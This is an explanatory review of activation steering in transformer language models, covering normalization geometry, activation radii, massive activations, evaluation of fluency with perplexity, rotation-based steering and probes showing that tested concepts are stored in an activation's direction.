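# Spherical geometry from normalization layers and activation steering by rotation

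## What is activation steering, and why might the length of an activation matter?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer as a vector of numbers, called the token's activation or hidden state. To steer the model, one chooses a direction in the space of these vectors that seems to represent a property, such as cheerfulness or truthfulness, and pushes the activations in that direction as the model writes. A push of the right strength toward cheerfulness makes the text more cheerful, but pushing too hard turns it into gibberish.

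The usual steering methods change both the direction and the length of an activation vector. Whether they should change both is an open question, which arises from how a transformer treats length.

### The transformer block

A transformer carries each token's activation through a stack of blocks. Each block contains two modules: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token separately. In most current models a module reads a normalized copy of the activation and adds its output to the original:

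$$h_{\text{next}} = h + f(\text{Norm}(h))$$

Here $f$ is the attention module in the first half of the block and the MLP in the second. The bare $h$ on the right is the skip path, which carries the activation past the module unchanged. The resulting running sum is the residual stream.

The normalization step is usually RMSNorm, which divides the activation by the root mean square of its $n$ coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, the gain $g$:

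$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released since 2023, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, dropped that subtraction because it took computing time and did little to improve quality.

Normalization is meant to keep training stable. The original transformer normalized the residual stream itself after every addition. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that such a model needs a carefully tuned warm-up with tiny learning steps. One German-to-English model scored about 34 for translation quality with the warm-up and 8.45 without it. Moving the normalization inside the block, as in the formula above, made the warm-up unnecessary.

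Doubling the length of $h$ doesn't change $\text{Norm}(h)$. The module's input therefore depends only on the activation's direction, which is why people describe normalized activations as points on or near a sphere. Length still matters because of the skip path, where the block adds the module's output to the original, unnormalized $h$. That output has the same size whether $h$ is long or short, so later blocks have a harder time turning a long activation. For example, if the output has length 20 and is at right angles to the activation, it turns an activation of length 100 by about 11 degrees and one of length 200 by about 6.

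The length of an activation, its radius, tends to grow with depth because each module adds its output to the activation. If all the outputs had the same length and lay at right angles to each other, the radius after $n$ additions would be $\sqrt{n}$ times that length. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides by this factor to cancel the growth. Measured growth varies between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports a factor of 4.3 across the layers it analysed in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Because of this growth, deeper blocks contribute relatively less to the sum, which *SiameseNorm* (2026) treats as a design defect. Some recent models, such as the one in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), normalize each module's output as well as its input, which limits the size of each addition but leaves the skip path unchanged.

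### Finding a direction for a concept

Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis. In plain words, a model represents a high-level property as a direction in activation space, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. The hypothesis does not say how to find the direction. The commonest recipe is the difference in means: run the model on examples that show the property and on examples that lack it, average the activations of each group, and subtract. Dividing by the length of the result gives a unit vector, the concept direction:

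$$d = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}$$

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) traces the method to Turner and colleagues, who in 2023 took the difference between the activations of two contrasting prompts, and to Rimsky and colleagues, who averaged this difference over many pairs. The number of examples and the choice of tokens still vary. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) uses 256 pairs and takes the activation at the last token of each prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use 500 generated texts for each side of the contrast and average over all their tokens.

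The subtraction picks up every systematic difference between the two groups, including unwanted ones. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by drawing about 90% of their examples from one topic. They used a close variant of the recipe, subtracting the average over all the concepts in the dataset. The resulting vector pointed mostly toward the planted topic (it had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction), and its steering score fell by 46%. Handling length differently would not correct this error in direction. Comparisons between steering methods are most informative when every method uses the same direction.

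### Adding a direction, removing a direction

Additive steering adds a multiple of the concept direction to the activation, usually at one layer and at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes away from the concept. Directional ablation instead removes whatever component the activation already has along the direction:

$$h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d$$

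Ablation needs no coefficient, but Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering* that it cannot remove only part of the component. Both edits generally change the activation's length as well as its angle.

### The trouble with the coefficient

When steering adds a vector to the activation, the result depends heavily on the coefficient $\alpha$. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 across many personas and traits. Expression of the trait usually rose at first, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout, to nearly zero at the top of the range. A few traits, mostly related to formatting and style, did benefit from stronger steering.

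Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain what happens when $\alpha$ is very large. A model normalizes the activation a final time before it predicts the next token. The skip path carries $\alpha d$ to that point unchanged, while the outputs of the later modules stay bounded because those modules read normalized inputs. Once $\alpha d$ is much larger than the other terms in the sum, dividing by the total length leaves only $d$, and the prediction no longer depends on the prompt. At a coefficient of 200 along a direction for joy, the models' most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", whether or not they fit the sentence.

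How large a steering coefficient can be before it is too large depends on the model. For one set of tasks, *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) searched coefficients from 5 to 40 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 200 to 800 for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, two models of similar size. Differences in radius are a likely explanation, since adding a vector of length 40 changes an activation of length 50 far more than one of length 1,000. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured the length of the unnormalized difference in means as a share of the radius. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 within the Qwen3 family, with no clear relation to model size. In these unnormalized units, larger models looked easier to steer. Correcting the units removed the trend, but so did correcting either the outcome measure or the choice of layer and strength.

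The natural remedy is to state strength as a fraction of the radius, so that $\alpha = c\lVert h \rVert$, as Wu and colleagues and Xenos and colleagues do. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) similarly gives strength in units of the typical activation size at the layer, and uses the highest value that keeps incoherent answers at or below 10%.

This makes numbers comparable, but Wu and colleagues still found that the effect rose and then fell as $c$ grew. Layers also still respond differently to the same coefficients. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) studied a 2-billion-parameter model whose typical radius jumped from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. The push scaled with that radius, so the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and coherence collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse to the harder push, but relative to the radius the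 push should have been about the same. This suggests that something besides radius, perhaps the small number of blocks left to absorb the edit, also limits the size of a usable push.

### Measuring what steering does

To show that one steering method is better than another, researchers need to measure both the benefit and the damage of each. The benefit, or task effect, is how far the steered model moves towards the intended behaviour. Aparin and Gaintseva, for example, count correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. They also measure the share of continuations with positive sentiment and the share that a classifier rates as non-toxic. Other researchers use a second language model to grade the text.

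Damage is harder to measure. Capability benchmarks test whether the model can still do unrelated tasks. The usual choice is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Aparin and Gaintseva use a fixed set of 300 MMLU questions. At an accuracy near 60%, a score on 300 questions has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so only sizeable drops are informative. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, add that a multiple-choice format cannot detect changes in how a model writes, so a model might pick the right answer and still be unable to finish a paragraph.

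For fluency, most papers report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\Big)$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are the tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Papers use this number in two quite different ways.

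**Fixed-text perplexity** measures how well the steered model predicts text that people wrote, often from Wikipedia. Aparin and Gaintseva compute it on 200 passages and divide it by the unsteered model's perplexity on the same passages to get the perplexity ratio. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), steering against a fabrication direction taken from the response raised perplexity steeply, to 7.99, 48.17 and 276 at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A fabrication direction taken from the last token of the prompt gave 5.23, 7.28 and 13.85, and random vectors left perplexity near its baseline. The harm therefore depends on more than the size of the push.

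Testing a steered model on fixed text may not reveal a tendency to fall into loops, though, because the model never has to read its own output. And a model successfully steered towards gloom might predict an encyclopedia less well but still write good gloomy prose.

**Output perplexity** is the perplexity that a model without steering assigns to text generated by the steered model. Vu and Nguyen compute it with the unsteered version of the same model. At mild steering strengths, the measure can agree with other evidence. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), mean output perplexity rose from 2.27 without steering to 2.48 and 2.60 under two kinds of steering, and a judge model's fluency grade fell from 4.16 out of 5 to about 4.

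Perplexity can be badly misleading at high steering strengths, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so has low perplexity. In an example from Macocco and colleagues, a passage that repeats "Carrots are carrot" has a perplexity of 4.29, while a fluent sentence about a young rabbit dreaming of the sun has 17.47. Across 48 combinations of model and method, they found a rank correlation of zero between output perplexity and judged fluency. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, correlated with fluency at 0.81.

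Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found that perplexity can either rise or fall when steering ruins a model's output. As steering strength rose tenfold, the perplexity of text from Llama-3.2-3B went from 14.9 to 1,869.8, a clear sign that the text had broken down. For the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-1B, perplexity fell from 60.5 to 19.6, even though the output was strings such as "contentment contentment". Low output perplexity is therefore weak evidence of fluency unless a person, or at least a judge model, has also checked the text.

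### Turning without stretching

A modest response to the problems with large coefficients is to add the steering vector as usual, then rescale each steered activation to the length it had before the edit. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) uses this rescaling, known as norm restoration, as one of several guards against degraded and repetitive text.

Vu and Nguyen go further and replace addition with rotation, which turns the activation by a chosen angle without changing its length. They argue that because every module receives a normalized activation, the direction carries the representation, and steering should change only the direction. The angle sets the steering strength, and 30 degrees is the same change in direction for an activation of any length, in any layer of any model. The method assumes that concepts are encoded in direction and that preserving the activation's length keeps the model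 fluent. Aparin and Gaintseva tested both assumptions, and only the first largely held up.

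## Does normalization place activations on a sphere?

Normalization places the input of every attention module and MLP on a sphere, or on a stretched sphere after the gain is applied. This follows from the formula and holds for any activation. Normalization does not place the residual stream itself on a sphere, because the length of an activation there depends on the sum of module outputs. How similar those lengths are has to be measured. The case for steering by rotation relies both on the normalization of module inputs and on residual stream activations having similar lengths, and the second claim is much less secure.

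### Two normalizations, two spheres

Leave the gain aside for now. RMSNorm divides an activation $h$ by the root mean square of its $n$ coordinates, which equals $\lVert h \rVert / \sqrt{n}$. Therefore

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The output points in the same direction as $h$ and always has length $\sqrt{n}$. RMSNorm sends every activation except the zero vector to the sphere of radius $\sqrt{n}$ around the origin. (Real implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. It makes a noticeable difference only when $h$ is extremely short.)

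Take $h = (3, 1, -1, 1)$. The squares of its coordinates add up to 12, so their mean is 3 and the root mean square is about 1.73. Dividing $h$ by this gives $(1.73, 0.58, -0.58, 0.58)$, which has length 2, the square root of the number of coordinates.

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes LayerNorm as a projection followed by a scaling. The projection subtracts the mean from every coordinate. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) points out that this removes the component of $h$ along the uniform vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. The coordinates now sum to zero, so the vector lies in a hyperplane with one dimension fewer than the original space. The scaling then sets the vector's length to $\sqrt{n}$.

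The mean of $(3, 1, -1, 1)$ is 1, and subtracting it leaves $(2, 0, -2, 0)$. The standard deviation is about 1.41, and dividing by it gives $(1.41, 0, -1.41, 0)$, which again has length 2. With four coordinates, the zero-mean vectors fill a three-dimensional space, so LayerNorm's outputs lie on an ordinary sphere of radius 2. RMSNorm's outputs cover a sphere with one more dimension.

RMSNorm kept the direction of $h$, while LayerNorm turned it by about 35 degrees because the mean was large compared with the differences between coordinates. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states that multiplying LayerNorm's input by a positive number, or adding the same number to every coordinate, leaves the output unchanged. For example, $(8, 6, 4, 6)$ gives the same output as $(3, 1, -1, 1)$. So in a model with LayerNorm, any part of an added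 steering vector that lies along the uniform vector has no effect on the next module's input.

### The gain and the ellipsoid

The gain scales each axis separately, which turns the sphere into an ellipsoid unless all the gains have the same absolute value. For LayerNorm, this scaling also tilts the hyperplane, and *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) locates the outputs where the tilted hyperplane meets the ellipsoid. LayerNorm usually adds a learned bias as well, which shifts the whole shape away from the origin.

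A simple example shows why this matters for rotation. In two dimensions, normalized vectors form a circle of radius 1.41. A gain of $(2, 1)$ stretches the circle into an ellipse that reaches 2.83 along the first axis and 1.41 along the second. The gain takes the normalized vector $(1.41, 0)$ to $(2.83, 0)$. Rotating that by 90 degrees gives $(0, 2.83)$, which is twice as far out as the ellipse reaches in that direction, so normalizing an activation and applying the gain could never produce it. If the rotation comes before the gain, $(1.41, 0)$ becomes $(0, 1.41)$, and the gain leaves it unchanged, on the ellipse.

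The gain also changes angles. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles, but after a gain of $(2, 1)$ they become $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, which are 53 degrees apart. Two rotations by the same angle in the residual stream can therefore produce quite different angles at the input to a module's weights.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) leaves the gain out of its formulas. A matrix multiplication follows each RMSNorm, so the gain can be absorbed into the matrix by rescaling its columns, without changing the computation. The module's input is then a point on an exact sphere, and the gain is part of the module's weights. Rotating an activation is safe in the residual stream or just after the division by length, but rotating it after the gain has been applied can produce inputs that never occur in the unmodified model.

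### How length still acts

The module's input does not depend on the activation's length. For any positive number $c$,

$$\text{Norm}(ch) = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{ch}{c\lVert h \rVert} = \text{Norm}(h)$$

The same holds for LayerNorm, since the mean and the standard deviation both grow by the factor $c$. The module's output is therefore the same as well, while the skip path carries the longer vector to the addition:

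$$h_{\text{next}} = ch + f(\text{Norm}(h)) = c\left(h + \tfrac{1}{c} f(\text{Norm}(h))\right)$$

The next module normalizes its input, which removes the factor $c$ in front but not the factor $1/c$. Multiplying an activation's radius by $c$ is therefore equivalent to dividing the module's output by $c$ and, by the same argument, the outputs of all later modules at that token.

Because the model also normalizes before its final prediction, an activation's radius affects the result only through how much later modules can change the activation's direction. If steering shrinks an activation drastically, the next module's output replaces it almost entirely. Lengthening the activation makes later modules alter the edit less, while restoring its original length leaves their influence unchanged. Experiments are needed to determine which of these keeps text more fluent.

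### How thin is the shell?

None of this requires radii in the residual stream to be similar. A model could have radii from 1 to 1,000 at the same layer, and every module would still receive inputs of length $\sqrt{n}$. Describing activations as lying on a sphere usually also implies that they lie near a thin shell. The coefficient of variation of the radii measures how thin that shell is. If the mean radius is 100 and the coefficient is 5%, most activations have radii between 90 and 110.

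Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs built from TruthfulQA. The coefficients ranged from 2.5% to 7.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. This is part of their reason for modeling activation space as a sphere. Some individual layers had higher coefficients, up to 16.5% in the first three layers of Falcon-7B. After the first three layers, no layer of these four models exceeded 8.5%, and the highest value among eight models was 14.6%, in GPT-OSS-20B.

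High dimension alone produces some of this concentration. If the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama-3.1-8B activation were independent draws from one normal distribution, the coefficient of variation of its length would be about 1.1%. So a thin shell is weak evidence that training produced spherical structure. The lengths of real activations vary several times more than this, and probes can test whether the extra variation carries information about a concept.

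Aparin and Gaintseva measured radii in seven models on ten collections of text, ranging from news to computer code. They took activations three quarters of the way through each model and compared three groups of tokens. The coefficients of variation, averaged over the collections, were:

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |
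| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |

For the last prompt token, the activations of the Llama and Qwen models lie in a shell about as thin as the one Dalili and colleagues found, but those of Gemma-2-9B-it do not. Gemma's coefficient also ranges from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers, while that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stays between 5% and 13%. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that the cause is Gemma's architecture, which normalizes each module's output as well as its input.

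That is unlikely to be the full explanation. Dalili and colleagues also measured Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model with the same design, and found a coefficient of only 5.4% to 12.8% beyond the first three layers. The choice of text doesn't explain the gap either, because Gemma-2-9B-it also had a coefficient of 51% on TruthfulQA. Two possible explanations remain. One team measured the end of a prompt and the other the end of an answer, and Gemma-2-9B-it is instruction-tuned, whereas Gemma-2-2B is a base model. No experiment has separated the effects of these two differences.

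Generated tokens matter most in practice because steering usually acts while the model writes. For six of the seven models, the coefficient is between 11% and 21%. The shell is thicker than at the last prompt token for the five Llama and Qwen models in this group, but much thinner for Gemma-2-9B-it. The exception is the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, at 89.6%. A few tokens with very large radii would be enough to produce this figure, but Aparin and Gaintseva report only that this model's radii are less stable when it writes freely.

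Tokens with unusually large radii explain the figures of 100% to 479% for whole prompts. If a prompt has 99 tokens with radius 1 and one with radius 50, the coefficient of variation is 327%, even though 99 of the radii are identical. In the Llama and Qwen models the outlier is the first token, and the spread is much lower after the first few positions. Forcing all tokens onto one shared radius would be a drastic edit, and Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that norm preservation should mean keeping each token's own radius.

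Radius grows with depth, so each layer has its own shell, usually larger than the previous layer's. The relative spread of the radii does not grow with depth. In all seven models, the radii of last prompt tokens were most uniform after the final block.

### The outsized first token

These extreme values, called massive activations, occur in a few coordinates of a few tokens, nearly always including the first token, and are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues found that the effect depends mostly on a token's position, not on the word. When they placed the vocabulary items of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of the text, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations. The same items rarely did so in later positions.

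Sun and colleagues explain the mechanism as follows. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention modules apply the same linear map to it in every prompt, turning it toward a particular direction. An early MLP then amplifies the component along this direction, roughly in proportion to its square, and writes the result into a few coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the second of 32 blocks. The values persist until the 31st block, where another MLP cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

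*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar jump at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B and showed that the gain contributes to it. The first token's large coordinates coincide with large gains, so its vector is much longer than those of other tokens after the normalization step. It points along one of the ellipsoid's long axes.

Between the jump and the cancellation, only the skip path maintains the massive values, as *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. The scaling argument above explains why they last. In the affected coordinates, the middle modules typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those already there. An output a hundredth as long as the activation can turn it by at most 0.6 degrees. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues observed that the first token's activation barely changed in length or direction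 through the middle layers, and that it pointed in nearly the same direction for different prompts.

Normalization therefore gives the attention modules almost the same input for the first token every time. Many attention heads put a large share of their attention on this token, whichever token it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, and a token with a nearly constant input provides a default place for attention that is not useful elsewhere.

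This is a hazard for steering methods that edit every prompt token. If the first token's activation is 50 times as long as an ordinary one, adding a vector of ordinary length would turn it by about one degree. A 30-degree rotation would turn it as far as any other token, and could disturb the attention sink that addition would leave nearly intact.

Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes one camp that regards them as a by-product of the architecture and another that regards them as functional. It tests the idea that a model creates them because the residual stream offers no stable channel for information. The experiment split the stream into a part that modules could freely overwrite and a protected part that they could only add to, and massive activations still appeared.

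Other changes do shrink the largest activations. In the small model Pythia-410M, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) recorded a largest coordinate of 17,536, on the first token at layer 8. With a learned gate on the output of attention, the largest value was 378. A pilot study, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), replaced the plain running sum of the residual stream with a learned, weighted selection of earlier outputs. The average largest value fell from 97.9 to 38.9, but attention to sinks did not fall.

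### Models without normalization

Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch to test the effect of normalization. The largest activation value was 3,818 in the standard design and 520 when each module's output was normalized as well as its input. A third version replaced normalization with Dynamic Tanh, which applies an S-shaped function to each coordinate separately, and its largest value was 153. Perplexity was between 9.8 and 10.1 in all three, so good language modelling does not require unusually large radii. Attention sinks also remained in all three and were strongest with Dynamic Tanh.

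Dynamic Tanh computes $\tanh(a h_i)$ for each coordinate $h_i$, with a learned number $a$, before applying the gain. Its outputs lie inside a box and depend on the activation's length. With $a = 1$, the vector $(3, 1, -1, 1)$ becomes $(1.00, 0.76, -0.76, 0.76)$, with length 1.65. Doubling the input gives $(1.00, 0.96, -0.96, 0.96)$, with length 1.95 and a different direction. The usual argument for rotation therefore fails in such a model, because it assumes that an activation's length doesn't affect what modules receive.

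Dynamic Tanh seems to match ordinary normalization only in sufficiently deep models. In *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured a perplexity of 37.3 with Dynamic Tanh and 21.6 with ordinary normalization in 12-layer models, but 17.64 and 17.57 in 36-layer models. Its successors Derf and DyISRU, both from 2026, also act on each coordinate separately but replace the tanh with other bounded functions.

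Researchers can also remove normalization from a model that was trained with it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did this for all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the division by each activation's own standard deviation with division by a fixed average. They removed the layers one at a time and fine-tuned the model after each removal, because removing all of them at once destroyed it. On a filtered test set, the final loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's, but the largest model failed badly on a few sequences outside that set.

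Radii were more even in the versions of GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm, although doubling an activation in these models doubles its contribution to the next module's input. The first token's radius climbed to about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stayed between 300 and 500 without it. The training included a term that rewarded even radii, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without that term. The share of attention heads with a sink on the first token fell only from 55.3% to 45.3% when LayerNorm was removed.

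Given this result, normalization evidently does not keep the residual stream near a shell. If anything, it lets activation lengths diverge, because a module that receives normalized inputs works equally well whatever their original length. The exact sphere inside the modules therefore gives little reason to expect the approximate shell outside them.

Removing LayerNorm also disabled a mechanism in GPT-2 that depends on the length of the activation. Certain neurons in the last MLP, known as confidence neurons, add a large vector to the activation that raises the scores of all possible next tokens about equally. This shift alone doesn't change the probabilities, but the vector also lengthens the activation, so the final normalization shrinks everything else in it and the prediction becomes less certain. In GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm, these neurons no longer had any effect, and the model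 was overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

### Models that stay on a sphere by design

The normalized transformer, or nGPT, makes the spherical picture exactly true of the residual stream. Loshchilov and others introduced it in 2024, and Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, extended it to larger models. The design has no RMSNorm or LayerNorm layers in front of its modules. It rescales the activation to length 1 after every update instead:

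$$h \leftarrow \text{Norm}\big(h + \alpha_A \odot (h_A - h)\big)$$

Here $h_A$ is the output of the attention module, also rescaled to length 1, and $\alpha_A$ holds a learned step size for each coordinate. $\text{Norm}$ divides by the length without any gain. The activation moves part of the way toward the module's output and then returns to the sphere. The MLP update has the same form. Training also keeps the vectors that make up the weight matrices, including the embeddings, at length 1. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) rescales them before each training step.

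Loshchilov and Ginsburg trained models with 1 to 30 billion parameters that had about 3% lower validation loss than ordinary models of the same size. The largest one reached the same loss as its ordinary counterpart with about half as many training tokens. The two kinds of model differed in optimizer and learning-rate schedule as well as architecture, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the spherical geometry.

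Rotation would suit nGPT better than addition because a rotated activation would still have length 1. Adding a steering vector would change the activation's length, and with no normalization layer before the next module, that module would receive an input of a length that did not occur in training.

Zhang and colleagues keep the radius constant in another way, by turning each update into a rotation. They first remove the part of the module's output that lies along the activation, which leaves a perpendicular vector $z$. Its size relative to the activation, times a learned step size, is a number $\beta$, and the activation then rotates toward $z$ by the angle

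$$\theta = p \arctan(\beta / p)$$

With $p = 1$, the rule is the same as adding the vector and rescaling the sum to the activation's original length, which is norm restoration in a different setting. As $p$ grows, the rule approaches an earlier method called GeoNorm, which rotates the activation by $\beta$ radians. When $\beta = 1$, GeoNorm rotates the activation by 57 degrees, while the $p = 1$ version rotates it by 45 degrees.

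At 36 layers, the $p = 1$ version had a perplexity of 16.98 on educational web text, compared with 17.57 for ordinary normalization and 19.27 for GeoNorm. At 12 layers, ordinary normalization did slightly better than all the spherical versions. Small differences are weak evidence, because each result comes from a single random seed and the 24-layer $p = 1$ model did better than the 36-layer one. The results still suggest that a language model can learn well with a constant radius.

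Fixing the radius of activations can help or hurt, depending on the task. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) fixed the radius of the residual stream in transformers trained on two algebraic tasks. This sped up the learning of modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, but the constrained model failed on a task based on permutations of five objects.

Steering researchers have had little opportunity to use models of this kind. In January 2026, *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* reported no known pretrained weights for full-scale nGPT models. Aparin and Gaintseva used ordinary models in their steering experiments, as did Dalili and colleagues.

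## Is a concept stored in an activation's direction or in its length?

The concepts that researchers have tested are stored almost entirely in an activation's direction. This matters for steering by rotation, which does not change length and so could not change a concept stored in length. However, the tests cover only sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness, and they rely on the usual definitions of length and angle, which some researchers consider arbitrary.

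### Probing direction and length separately

A linear probe is a classifier that takes an activation $h$ as input. It computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a bias, $w \cdot h + b$, and picks one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. If a trained probe can tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the activations must contain information about sentiment.

Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes on the seven models whose radii they had measured. For each model and dataset, one probe received the raw activation $h$, another received the unit vector $h / \lVert h \rVert$, and a third received only the radius $\lVert h \rVert$. The datasets were TruthfulQA, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (longer film reviews) and CivilComments (online comments, some of them toxic). These are some of the accuracies:

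| Model | Dataset | Radius only | Raw activation | Unit vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SST-2 | 53.4% | 92.5% | 92.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | 50.5% | 86.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | 57.9% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | TruthfulQA | 51.7% | 57.6% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | SST-2 | 48.8% | 71.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | CivilComments | 46.6% | 65.9% | 65.0% |
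| Gemma-2-9B-it | IMDB | 51.1% | 75.4% | 74.5% |

Rescaling the activations to length 1 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset, and raised it slightly in 10 of them. Using length alone gave an average accuracy of 51.9%, where guessing would give about 50%. Its lowest score was 45.2%, which suggests that a few points either way are noise.

Gemma-2-9B-it is the most interesting case because its activations vary widely in length, so length could easily encode a concept. Length alone still predicted nothing. But the probes on raw activations were also much weaker for Gemma than for the other models, so there was less information to locate.

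TruthfulQA may be a small exception. Radius alone scored above 50% on it in all seven models, with an average of 54.0%. That could reflect a weak link between truthfulness and length, or a quirk of the questions, which were the same for all seven models.

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) measured the length of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's last-token activations on TruthfulQA questions paired with either correct or incorrect answers. The mean activation length differed by less than 1% between correct and incorrect answers at each of the model's 32 layers.

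A 1% difference in radius is of little use to a classifier. Suppose the radii in each group follow a normal distribution with a spread of 6%, roughly what Aparin and Gaintseva measured for this model at the end of TruthfulQA prompts. The best cut-off between the groups would then be right about 53% of the time. Their radius-only probe scored 53.8% on the same model and dataset, which is consistent with this estimate.

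You et al. conclude that truthfulness must lie mostly in direction. The unit-vector probe supports this better than the equal mean radii do, since it reached 81.1% without any information about length. Equal mean radii can't establish the conclusion by themselves, because the two groups' radii could still differ in spread.

### What the probes leave open

All four datasets pose a two-way choice. A property that comes in degrees, such as the intensity of an emotion, might depend on length in a way these probes would miss. A radius-only probe can also set only a single cut-off, so it would fail on a concept that made some activations unusually short and others unusually long.

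A probe shows what someone can decode from an activation, which may differ from what the model uses. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of a probe for French that could pick up on signs of maleness if French texts were disproportionately about men. Steering experiments test more directly what the model uses, because they change the activation and measure the effect on the output.

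A transformer could use a concept stored in an activation's length, even though every module receives a normalized input. Adding a module's output turns a short activation further than a long one, so a difference in length can become a difference in direction that the next module can detect. A concept could therefore be stored in length at one layer and in direction at the next. Aparin and Gaintseva found no sign of this for their concepts, as radius-only probes stayed near chance from layer to layer.

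### What length does carry

Some neural networks store information by magnitude. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence from memory. These networks read one token at a time and carry everything forward in a single vector. Some of them gave each position in the sequence its own order of magnitude rather than its own direction, much as the number 3.75 holds the digits 3, 7 and 5 at different scales. Reading a later item requires first removing the earlier ones, which are stored at larger magnitudes, so these are called "onion representations".

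Onion representations are a counterexample to the idea that every feature has its own direction, but they are weaker evidence that a transformer might store concepts in an activation's length. Normalization divides the whole vector by one number, so it would remove an onion representation's overall size but keep the ratios between its layers.

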